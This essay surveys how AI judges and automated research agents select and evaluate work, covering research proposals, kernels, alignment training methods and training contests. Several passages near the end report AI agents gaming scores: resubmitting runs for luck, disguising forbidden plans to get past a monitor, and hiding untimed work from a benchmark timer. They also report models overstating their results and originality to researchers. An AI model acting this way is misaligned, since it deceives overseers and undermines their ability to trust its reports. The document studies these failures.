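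## Essays, advice and research proposals, where no answer key exists

Ord's point about abilities that developers can't check applies most directly to open-ended tasks, which have no reference answer or test to show whether a result is good. Suppose a model writes a hundred research proposals. No two are alike, so a vote can't pick a winner, and no program can test whether a proposal would work. Carrying out all the projects would take far more effort than writing the proposals, so a person or another model has to read and judge them.

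Experts, the natural judges of such work, often disagree. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an average agreement between peer reviewers of 0.17 across 48 studies, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the paper's own study, the people who rated short research pitches reached only 0.03 to 0.05. This makes it hard even to measure how good a judge is. A model's verdict on a formal proof is wrong if a proof checker contradicts it, but its verdict on a proposal may contradict one expert and match the next.

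### How TASTE got experts to agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of judgement about AI safety research. They started with 93 proposals by professional researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. They added some questions of their own, kept 45, and had the same model write three new proposals for each. One of these proposals would study whether an AI system can evade monitoring more easily if it detects side effects such as delays.

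Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. Four of them read each set of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. This took each researcher about ten minutes per proposal.

Baig and colleagues checked whether a preference was more than one person's opinion by comparing it with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Before the discussions, preferences matched 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Discussion alone didn't improve this figure, which was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher still reported strong confidence after the discussion, preferences matched 68% of the time, compared with 59% for strong confidence before it. Researchers may have learned from the discussions which of their own judgements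 to trust, although the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

Agreement rose to about 80% when the preference was confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues kept only such pairs and let no proposal appear in more than ten of them. That left 92 pairs from 50 proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%. The choice of which pairs to drop to meet the limit of ten was somewhat arbitrary, and other choices gave agreement between 70% and 82%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model's score depends a good deal on how well it matches that person's taste.

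Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In about a third of cases, one of them had misread the proposal or didn't know of earlier work, or both found the text confusing. More careful reading could resolve most of these disagreements. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. An experiment could settle a dispute about a technique, but not one about how much novelty should count.

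### Near-chance results for models

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the same pairs at their highest reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The weakest model did so about 41% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models at other tasks, scored close to 50%.

With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Picking the best of many models makes this problem worse. If 19 models guessed at random, the best score would average about 60%.

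There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal separately. No other model improved with effort in both formats. But both formats used the same 92 pairs, so luck with those pairs could have raised both results.

Baig and colleagues tested several models released after Fable 5. None did better than it, and all of their scores were within the range that guessing could produce. The results give little sign that this kind of judgement improves as models get better at other tasks.

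Part of the weakness comes from identifiable biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, although Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders to reduce this effect. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, even though they and the researchers were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on pairs of proposals for the same question by 17 points, but this figure comes from only 18 pairs.

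The comparison with people also isn't quite even, because the researchers could talk to a colleague and change their minds, while each model judged alone. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched each other less often than Fable 5's choices matched the final labels, though those labels cover only the clearest cases.

Models do much better at research judgement when experiments give them feedback than when they must judge before anyone has run an experiment, as in TASTE. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models fixed research problems with measurable scores and had them design one experiment after another. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human attempt with less than half as much experimental compute.

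### What a judge's accuracy is worth in samples

The normal model of selection, in which a judge's scores have a correlation of $r$ with true quality, makes it possible to turn these percentages into compute. For two random proposals, the difference in quality and the difference in score then also have a correlation of $r$. The judge is right when the two differences have the same sign, which happens with probability

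$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}.$$

A judge with no skill has $r = 0$ and is right half the time. Solving for $r$ gives about 0.31 for an accuracy of 60% and 0.75 for 77%. The expected gain from selection is proportional to $r$, so we can calculate how many answers a perfect judge would need for the same gain. The table shows this number for different sample sizes.

| Accuracy on pairs | $r$ | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
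|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.31 | under 2 | 2 to 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 3 | 9 | 22 | 50 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 5 | 20 | 80 | 300 |

With a judge that is right 60% of the time, writing a hundred proposals and letting the judge choose is worth about as much as writing two or three and picking the best. Writing ten thousand is worth about as much as picking the best of five. If the judge is right 77% of the time, a hundred proposals are worth about as much as the best of 20. The margin of error in measuring the judge's accuracy therefore matters a great deal. At 50% accuracy, writing a hundred proposals is no better than writing one, while at 70% it is worth as much as picking the best of nine.

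With a perfect judge, a smaller model needs 4 proposals to match one from a larger model whose proposals are on average one standard deviation better. It needs 7 with the 77% judge and about 1,000 with the 60% judge. For open-ended work, a better judge can therefore save far more compute than a generator that uses less compute per proposal. But the 77% judge is a person, and a researcher would need about 17 hours to read a hundred proposals at ten minutes each.

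The conversion assumes that the pairs are typical, but Baig and colleagues chose pairs with clear differences. Scores in their full data had a standard deviation of about 0.94 points, so the gap between two random proposals has a standard deviation of about 1.3, while the gaps in TASTE are at least 2. If the researchers' scores are the true quality, 60% accuracy on these easier pairs implies that $r$ is only about 0.15. The judge's pick from 100 proposals would then be worse, on average, than a perfect judge's pick from two. The same correction lowers $r$ for the 77% judge to about 0.4, which makes its pick from 100 about as good as a perfect judge's pick from four.

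Best-of-n also compares answers to the same question, whereas in 74 of the 92 pairs the proposals addressed different questions. Fable 5 was right on 69% of those 74 pairs and 60% of all 92, so it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, which resemble best-of-n. A sample this small proves little, but it gives no reason to expect better results from actual selection.

Other features of TASTE, such as errors in its labels, make models look worse than they are. If a label and another researcher's preference are equally reliable and err independently, then 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score only 87%, and a judge that scores 60% would be right about 64% of the time. The proposal that judge picked from 100 would be about as good as the best of four, instead of the best of two or three.

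A model had also filtered the proposals in several rounds before the researchers scored them. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals in groups of four and kept the one it rated highest in each group. It then picked three of the remaining 20, partly by their similarity to proposals that people had written. This probably removed many of the differences in quality that models can detect, so a model might well do better on unfiltered proposals. If so, the first rounds of selection help more than the table implies, and later rounds help less.

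### Approving weak proposals

Before using compute on experiments, a research agent could have a judge reject proposals that can't answer their own question. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. Its proposals come from papers submitted to the ICLR machine learning conference from 2022 to 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. The benchmark includes only papers whose reviewers largely agreed about the soundness of the methods and excludes those with middling scores, which leaves 641 sound proposals and 458 weak ones.

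When asked for a structured assessment, 12 models approved an average of 74.0% of the weak proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. Approval fell to 19.9% for weak proposals, but also to 36.2% for sound ones. GPT-5.4 went from approving three quarters of the sound proposals to approving none. An agent that consulted related literature was also too optimistic.

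Such a judge helps little, because its approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound only by the ratio of these approval rates. That ratio was 20 for unit tests that pass 5% of wrong programs, but the models' average approval rates give only 1.2 with the ordinary instructions and 1.8 with the strict ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score under strict instructions, with a ratio of 2.4, and approved 66% of the sound proposals. Qwen3.5-122B had a higher ratio, 3.8, but approved only 17% of them. If a tenth of an agent's proposals are sound, filtering would raise the share to about 21% with Opus and 30% with Qwen, and sampling more proposals would not raise it further.

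The reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, so they may have spotted flaws that no one could find in the plan alone. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans only. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged weak, which suggests hindsight explains only a small part of the problem. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, and such individual judgements were unreliable in TASTE. The newest models tested are also several generations old.

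### Lists of criteria

Developers can make a vague judgement more reliable by splitting it into a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge can apply one by one. A rubric for a short story might cover the plot, the characters and the originality of the language. Developers can use the scores to select answers or, more often, as rewards for training.

A fixed rubric has the same weakness as a fixed reward model. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write stories that scored well on a fixed rubric. Its scores rose steadily, but its win rate against the original model did not, because it had learned what the judge rewarded rather than how to write better.

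Their alternative changes the goal during training. A frozen copy of the original model compares pairs of stories on a single criterion, and each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add a new criterion, which counts for half of the reward, while the earlier ones split the other half equally. By the time the model has learned to exploit one criterion, most of its reward depends on others.

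With this method, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while earlier methods stalled within a few hundred. Human judges preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 is the judge, the figure was 73.9%, compared with 57.5% for training with a fixed rubric. On another writing test, the two methods scored 80.9 and 80.3, and the original model scored 77.0.

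The human result is the most informative because it doesn't depend on two models sharing the same preferences. In the normal model, a 70.5% win rate means the average story improved by about 0.76 standard deviations. A judge that picks the better of two stories 60% of the time would gain roughly as much by choosing the best of 100 stories, and the trained model achieves this with a single attempt. If the people comparing the stories sometimes chose the worse one, the true improvement was larger.

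Motwani and colleagues also had the untrained model choose among its own stories at inference time. It compared every pair and submitted the story that won most often. Even with two candidates, GPT-5.2 picked the chosen story over a random one more than half the time. The rate rose with larger samples, and also when an 8-billion-parameter model replaced the smaller one. So a model can pick stories that are better than its average, at least as judged by another model. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, from 45 for 10 stories to 4,950 for 100.

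The same training improved health advice by 14.6% on HealthBench, where a model normally grades each answer against criteria that doctors wrote. Rubrics suit health advice better than fiction because a doctor can state in advance that a good answer must mention a certain warning sign. Criteria for what makes a research idea important are much harder to write in advance.

Baig and colleagues found that most models judged proposals somewhat better when they could see the researchers' scoring guide. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences helped only some models. The models' explanations suggest that they often drew crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

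### Learning from editors' decisions

If experts can't write their standards down, a model may be able to learn them from the experts' past choices, such as journal editors' decisions over decades about which papers to publish. A single reviewer's opinion is unreliable, but the journal in which a paper appears reflects many opinions, and across thousands of papers the errors average out.

Gong and colleagues tried this in eight social sciences. They reduced published articles to short pitches with the research question and theory but no methods, results or names. They then trained models to predict from these pitches which of four tiers the article's journal belonged to. Each field had about 2,100 to 5,600 training examples. They tested the models on articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

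The best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the researchers also recruited people.

| Judge of management pitches | Right tier |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained on past journal tiers | 59.2% |
| Majority of expert editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Average of 11 leading reasoning models | 31.1% |

Training this small model took about one hour per field on a single graphics processor. Using more inference compute for extended reasoning did not make GPT-5.5 more accurate in any of the eight fields. In management, training a model to reason before predicting the tier worked less well than training it to predict the tier directly, which is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics. A likely reason is that the tier depends on the habits of a profession, which a model can learn from examples but can't derive from the pitch.

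The trained models were also more confident when they were right, and their most confident predictions were highly accurate. A system could therefore submit an idea only when the judge is confident, and otherwise generate more. It would accept few bad ideas but would discard many good ones.

This test counted a prediction as right if it matched the journal's tier, rather than a quality grade from people or a model. Tier is an imperfect sign of merit because journals favour certain topics and theories, and a model can learn these preferences without learning what makes an idea good. The experts may have been judging merit, so their lower accuracy may partly reflect disagreement with the journals. Each pitch also received only 3.2 expert ratings on average.

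Selecting among machine-written ideas would be a harder test. Every pitch in the study came from a published article, so someone had already thought the idea worth pursuing. If a model generated thousands of pitches and submitted the one with the highest score, that pitch might only sound like an article in a leading journal, much as best-of-n selects answers that exploit a reward model's flaws. A judge trained on past decisions may also undervalue kinds of ideas editors haven't seen.

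In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) graded models' research ideas against later publications. They gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and measured how closely these matched what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions, but their concrete approaches matched much less closely. Under this test, a good idea gets no credit if nobody pursued it that year. The test also takes a year, so it can't help anyone choose among proposals today.

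### Selection by the model's own confidence

A system can avoid judges altogether by choosing the answer that the model wrote with the most confidence. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of these probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v,$$

measures how uncertain the model is, where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is 0.06. If ten tokens are equally likely, it is 2.3.

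*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples up to 128 answers, computes the median entropy over the last part of each one, where the conclusion usually is, and submits the answer with the lowest value. Selecting an answer this way takes almost no extra compute, because the model already calculates the probabilities used to compute entropy. Unlike voting, it doesn't require answers to match.

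On mathematics, science and programming questions, the method did about as well as majority voting. It also worked for turning a picture of a mechanical part into instructions for a design program, a task where voting is impractical. The selected designs were 20% better than single attempts. A program graded them by how much their shape overlapped with the correct one, so the task had an answer key, even though the selection method didn't use it.

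Giannone and colleagues did not test essays or research proposals, so it is uncertain how far this carries over to them. Confidence is a useful sign of quality when uncertainty comes from faulty reasoning. In a story, the passage a model is most confident about may only be the most predictable one. A model can also be confident and wrong, as GPT-OSS-20B was when its reasoning led it to an invented date.

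Giannone and colleagues accept that selection can't help when nearly every sample starts from the same mistaken assumption. For such cases, they give a second copy of the model extra guidance, such as an expert's rubric, and use its predictions to steer the first copy's answer from the opening words. On difficult health questions from HealthBench, 8 steered attempts improved the answers by up to 26.5% compared with 32 independent ones. The guidance resembles the grading criteria, so some of the gain comes from telling the model what a good answer should contain. For a new question, an expert would have to write those criteria, which could take longer than reading a few answers and choosing the best.

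## AI research with a measurable score

A research idea is much easier to judge if someone can carry it out and measure the result. A developer can time a new program to see whether it is faster, or train a small model with a new method and test it on a benchmark. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that much of AI research has no measurable score. When there is a score, an AI system can try hundreds of ideas and keep the best, and some of these ideas reduce the compute needed to train later models.

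### Faster programs for AI computing

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that uses automatic scoring to improve programs. A person supplies an evaluator, which runs each candidate program and scores it. Google's Gemini models receive some of the better programs so far and propose changes. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the system stores them in a database from which it selects programs for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language models producing the mutations. Each round builds on the last, unlike in best-of-n sampling, so many small changes can add up.

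Google has used several of the results in its own AI computing:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.
- A simplified circuit for multiplying matrices went into the design of one of Google's AI chips.
- A kernel, which here means a short program for one basic operation on a chip, became 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
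- FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models use, became up to 32.5% faster.

The figures for the Gemini kernel imply that it took up only about 5% of training time, so no speedup could have saved more than that. But even 1% of the compute used to train a model like GPT-3 would be enough for the model to write ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the saving applies to every later training run that uses the kernel.

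Kernels suit this method because testing one takes very little compute. The evaluator can time a new kernel and compare its output with the old kernel's, without training a model. A wrong kernel can still match the old one on the sample inputs and pass, which creates the same kind of accuracy ceiling as unit tests.

Other systems have since had similar successes. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system from January 2026 that wrote a kernel for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The kernel was more than 15% better than the best human version. The engineers who set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best human entries but was better executed.

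### Training methods for safer models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied the same approach to post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten alignment failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

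Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the others' results, chose a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. A monitor, also based on Claude, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

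The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieves 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore gains nothing from a method that works on only some of the benchmarks.

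The best method for deception achieved 82% of the possible improvement. It trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. The model learned to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. If it had been trained only on false statements, it might have learned to contradict everything.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, so five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, plus the GPUs. A researcher cost $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

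Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. The researchers might have fixed some of those ideas on a second attempt, but giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results either.

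### Why the best of 150 scores is too high

A benchmark score is partly luck, because it depends on which questions the test includes and on random choices in training. The method with the highest of 150 scores is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky. Suppose that the methods' true quality has a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the random error in their scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both are normally distributed, the winner's score is too high by an average of

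$$E[\text{highest of } N \text{ standard normal draws}] \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}.$$

For 150 methods, the first factor is about 2.65. If $\tau$ is 4 points and $\sigma$ is 3, the best-scoring method scores about 13 points above the average, and nearly 5 of those points come from luck. The agents' later methods built on earlier ones, so they were not independent draws, but the bias has the same cause.

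Random errors can inflate the score of the method that comes out on top. A new test corrects for this because its random errors did not affect which method won. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

The researchers then used the hidden scores to choose one of the leading methods for further testing. That choice could again favour a lucky method, so they used Petri, an automated audit that had played no part in the choice. In Petri, one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every type of failure and length of conversation. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

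Hidden tests also expose methods that work only on a particular benchmark. In one experiment, agents optimised for a single benchmark on prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows instructions hidden in the data it processes. Their best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

Even with several benchmarks, the highest-scoring methods were not always the best. On deception, the untrained model had an audit score of 7.5 (lower is better), a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the real improvement therefore came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these failures, too few to show whether further optimisation had stopped helping.

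The check on general abilities was also weak. Scores on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five. These drops passed the check because, with only 200 questions, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Some of the safety gains may therefore have made the models less useful.

### Training a strong model with weak labels

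Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a harder research problem, which is how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem resembles one that people may face when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Progress is measurable because the researchers have the correct labels and can withhold them from the agents. The score is the performance gap recovered,

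$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{a - a_\text{weak}}{a_\text{strong} - a_\text{weak}},$$

where $a$ is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak labels, $a_\text{weak}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $a_\text{strong}$ is what the strong model achieves when trained with correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.5 means 70% accuracy.

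The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in inference and training. The agents could submit predictions without limit and see the test-set score each time, so the 0.97 is biased upward, like any best score from many attempts. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming data that they had not optimised for, which is better evidence. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

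### When each check is a training run

To test a training method, someone has to train a model with it, so testing can cost far more than thinking of the method. If proposing a candidate costs $c_p$ and testing it costs $c_t$, a budget $B$ pays for

$$N = \frac{B}{c_p + c_t}$$

candidates. Suppose that a proposal costs $5 in inference. A small test takes half an hour of training and half an hour of benchmarking on one GPU, at $3 an hour. The table shows what $30,000 buys as the test gets larger. The last column uses the normal model of selection and assumes that the tests measure quality perfectly.

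| Size of test | Cost per candidate | Candidates | Expected gain from picking the best (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | $8 | 3,750 | 3.6 |
| 10× | $35 | 857 | 3.2 |
| 100× | $305 | 98 | 2.5 |
| 1,000× | $3,005 | 10 | 1.5 |

With the largest tests, the budget covers only ten candidates. The gain falls less sharply than the number of candidates, because the first few contribute most of it. But reducing the inference needed for each proposal no longer helps. If proposals used none of the budget, it would cover 10,000 of the smallest tests instead of 3,750, but still only ten of the largest.

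Larger tests also take longer. A training run that takes half an hour on one GPU would take about three weeks on the same GPU if it were a thousand times as large. Using more GPUs shortens the wait but doesn't lower the total cost. The delay matters most for a system like AlphaEvolve, which uses the results of one round to choose candidates for the next.

In their experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters and another 12 on one with 72 billion. Each agent had eight GPUs, so each model had about 16,000 GPU-hours. The agents tested 340 versions of the smaller model and 227 of the larger. On average, about 47 GPU-hours were available for each version of the smaller model and 71 for each version of the larger, roughly a hundred times the half-hour of training in the main experiment.

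Testing a large model doesn't always take long, though. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on the audit, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released scored 72%. However, Sonnet had optimised for this audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

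Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that observing them reliably may take many long runs. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to get feedback on.

One of their suggestions is to train a model to predict which experiments will work, and to run only the most promising. When tests are expensive, even a poor judge can be worth using. In the normal model, a judge that picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time raises expected quality by about 0.5 standard deviations when it chooses one of ten. The nine extra proposals cost $45, compared with $3,000 for a test.

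### Small experiments as a guide to large ones

A developer can also test ideas on a small scale, as an imperfect check on whether they work on a large scale. As with reward models, if the small-scale and large-scale results have a correlation of $r$, selecting ideas by the small test gives $r$ times the gain of selecting them by the large one.

If small and large test results have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 small tests is about as good as the best of 12 large ones. At the prices above, the small tests cost $8,000 and the large ones about $36,000. If the correlation is 0.25, the best of the 1,000 small tests is no better than the best of three large ones, which cost about $9,000, so the saving nearly disappears. A sensible compromise is to test many ideas on a small scale and repeat only the best few on a large one.

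There is little evidence on how high this correlation is in practice. It is probably high for kernels, because a kernel that runs faster in a short test should also run faster during months of training. Chen and colleagues' methods transferred to models up to 4.7 times as large, but the difference in size between a small open model and a leading commercial one is much larger.

Wen and colleagues also tried a much larger step, applying one of their agents' better methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, which could have been chance. The method relied on the untrained model's own preferences between two answers, which were too weak on the new data to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of eliciting these preferences would have helped, so this one failure doesn't rule out transfer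 in general.

Tests on small models can also reject good ideas. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed on their small models, which lacked the necessary abilities, but might work on more capable ones. Extra sampling on the small models would not show whether they do.

### Exploiting the score

When an AI system tries hundreds of ways to raise a score, some will raise it without improving what the score is meant to measure. Chen and colleagues checked the records of 1,601 methods and excluded 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well.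 The 2.4% includes only detected cheating.

Wen and colleagues' agents found more inventive tricks. One was to change the predicted label for a single test example and resubmit, because a higher score meant the new label was correct. On programming problems, where the task was to predict whether a solution was right, agents ran the solutions instead of learning from the weak labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and after they blocked some, the agents found others.

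A method can also exploit a score without breaking any rules. In the week-long experiment on the 32-billion-parameter model, the version that scored highest on the combined safety measure, at 48.0, refused too many harmless requests. The best permitted version scored 21.6. The researchers had expected excessive refusals and had added a separate check for them, which contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

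A contest to train an image classifier shows that even a simple score can need careful auditing. The goal is to train a neural network on one GPU, as quickly as possible, to recognise 94% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Researchers gave three models the record-holding program, which takes 1.98 seconds, and 100 million tokens per attempt to improve it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record. Claude Fable 5 cut the time to 1.83 seconds by training on shrunken images before full-size ones. The technique was known, but nobody had used it in the public versions of the contest.

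The contest software measured a 22.0% improvement for Fable 5's program, but only 7.6% remained after the researchers removed the tricks and timed the program 200 times. The model had moved some of the work to before the timer started and added an untimed 60-second pause to let the GPU cool down. In other attempts, it had resubmitted identical programs to try to get a faster machine. Each test took about two seconds of training, but people had to read the code to find out how much of the improvement was real. A research team can limit this work by auditing only the highest-scoring candidates, but it has to count the audits when it calculates how much work checking takes.

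### Failing to find a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had a measurable goal and a large budget but made little progress. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes.

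GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains made outside the rules. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that scored highest by chance, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. The researchers had to check every claim, which reduces the benefit of delegating the work.

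Inference compute can therefore substitute for better training only if the model has a reasonable chance of proposing something good, as well as a score to judge it by. If one proposal in 10,000 is as good as SDPO, a hundred experiments will find one only about 1% of the time, however accurate the score. Coverage limits repeated sampling in mathematics in the same way, but experiments take too much compute to overcome the limit with a million attempts.

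The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, but neither matched its results. Astra scored highest by building on part of the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Besides having the right idea, a model has to find bugs, choose settings and recognise when a disappointing result comes from a mistake in the code.

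The test is demanding because a successful published method is one of the best results from many researchers' attempts. It also covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say the models did far better than those of a year earlier would have. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an older agent, based on GPT-5, five research tasks with measurable goals and three attempts at each. The agent beat the existing methods in only one of the 15 attempts, but in that one it also beat the human researchers' solution.

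So far, these successes have not visibly sped up published improvements in algorithms. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running efforts, including chess programs, data compression, CIFAR-10 and a contest to train a small language model quickly. Language models contributed to some of the CIFAR-10 and language-model contest records, but METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven efforts, unlike in mathematics and the discovery of security flaws. In the language-model contest, people introduced Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's parameters, which cut training time by 21% in a single step. Public records may not include improvements that AI companies keep to themselves, such as most of what AlphaEvolve did for Google.

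## Open research questions, and how much of AI research can be checked cheaply

The agents in the Epoch AI test knew which score they had to beat, but in much of AI research, deciding what to measure is part of the work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can handle such open questions. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One concerned the personas a language model can take on and how well developers can control them. The other was how to warn users of table-based prediction models when new data differ from earlier data.

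For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and a separate allowance of GPU time. It could search the internet, but the papers' findings were not online. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the agent software. This surprised the study's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

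The agents began well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after quick tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. On the question about tables, the agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such warning method could exist. On the question about personas, it planned to spend 36 to 48 hours on three methods but settled on one after five.

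Both agents spent less than half of their credits, and a rerun suggests that spending more would not have helped. In the rerun, GPT-5.6 Sol used different software to work on the question about tables. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and produced a paper with many of the same faults. More reasoning before each action did help. In pilot runs with reasoning switched off, the papers were so poor that the researchers did not send them to the authors.

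### Finding a fault and repairing it

The agents could send their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, and to outside AI reviewing tools. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found. For example, one reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed measures does not show that every measure would fail, and the human grader called the same inference "a huge leap".

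The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The reviews listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave all the faults similar weight. One outside tool was much more lenient than the others, and both agents cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

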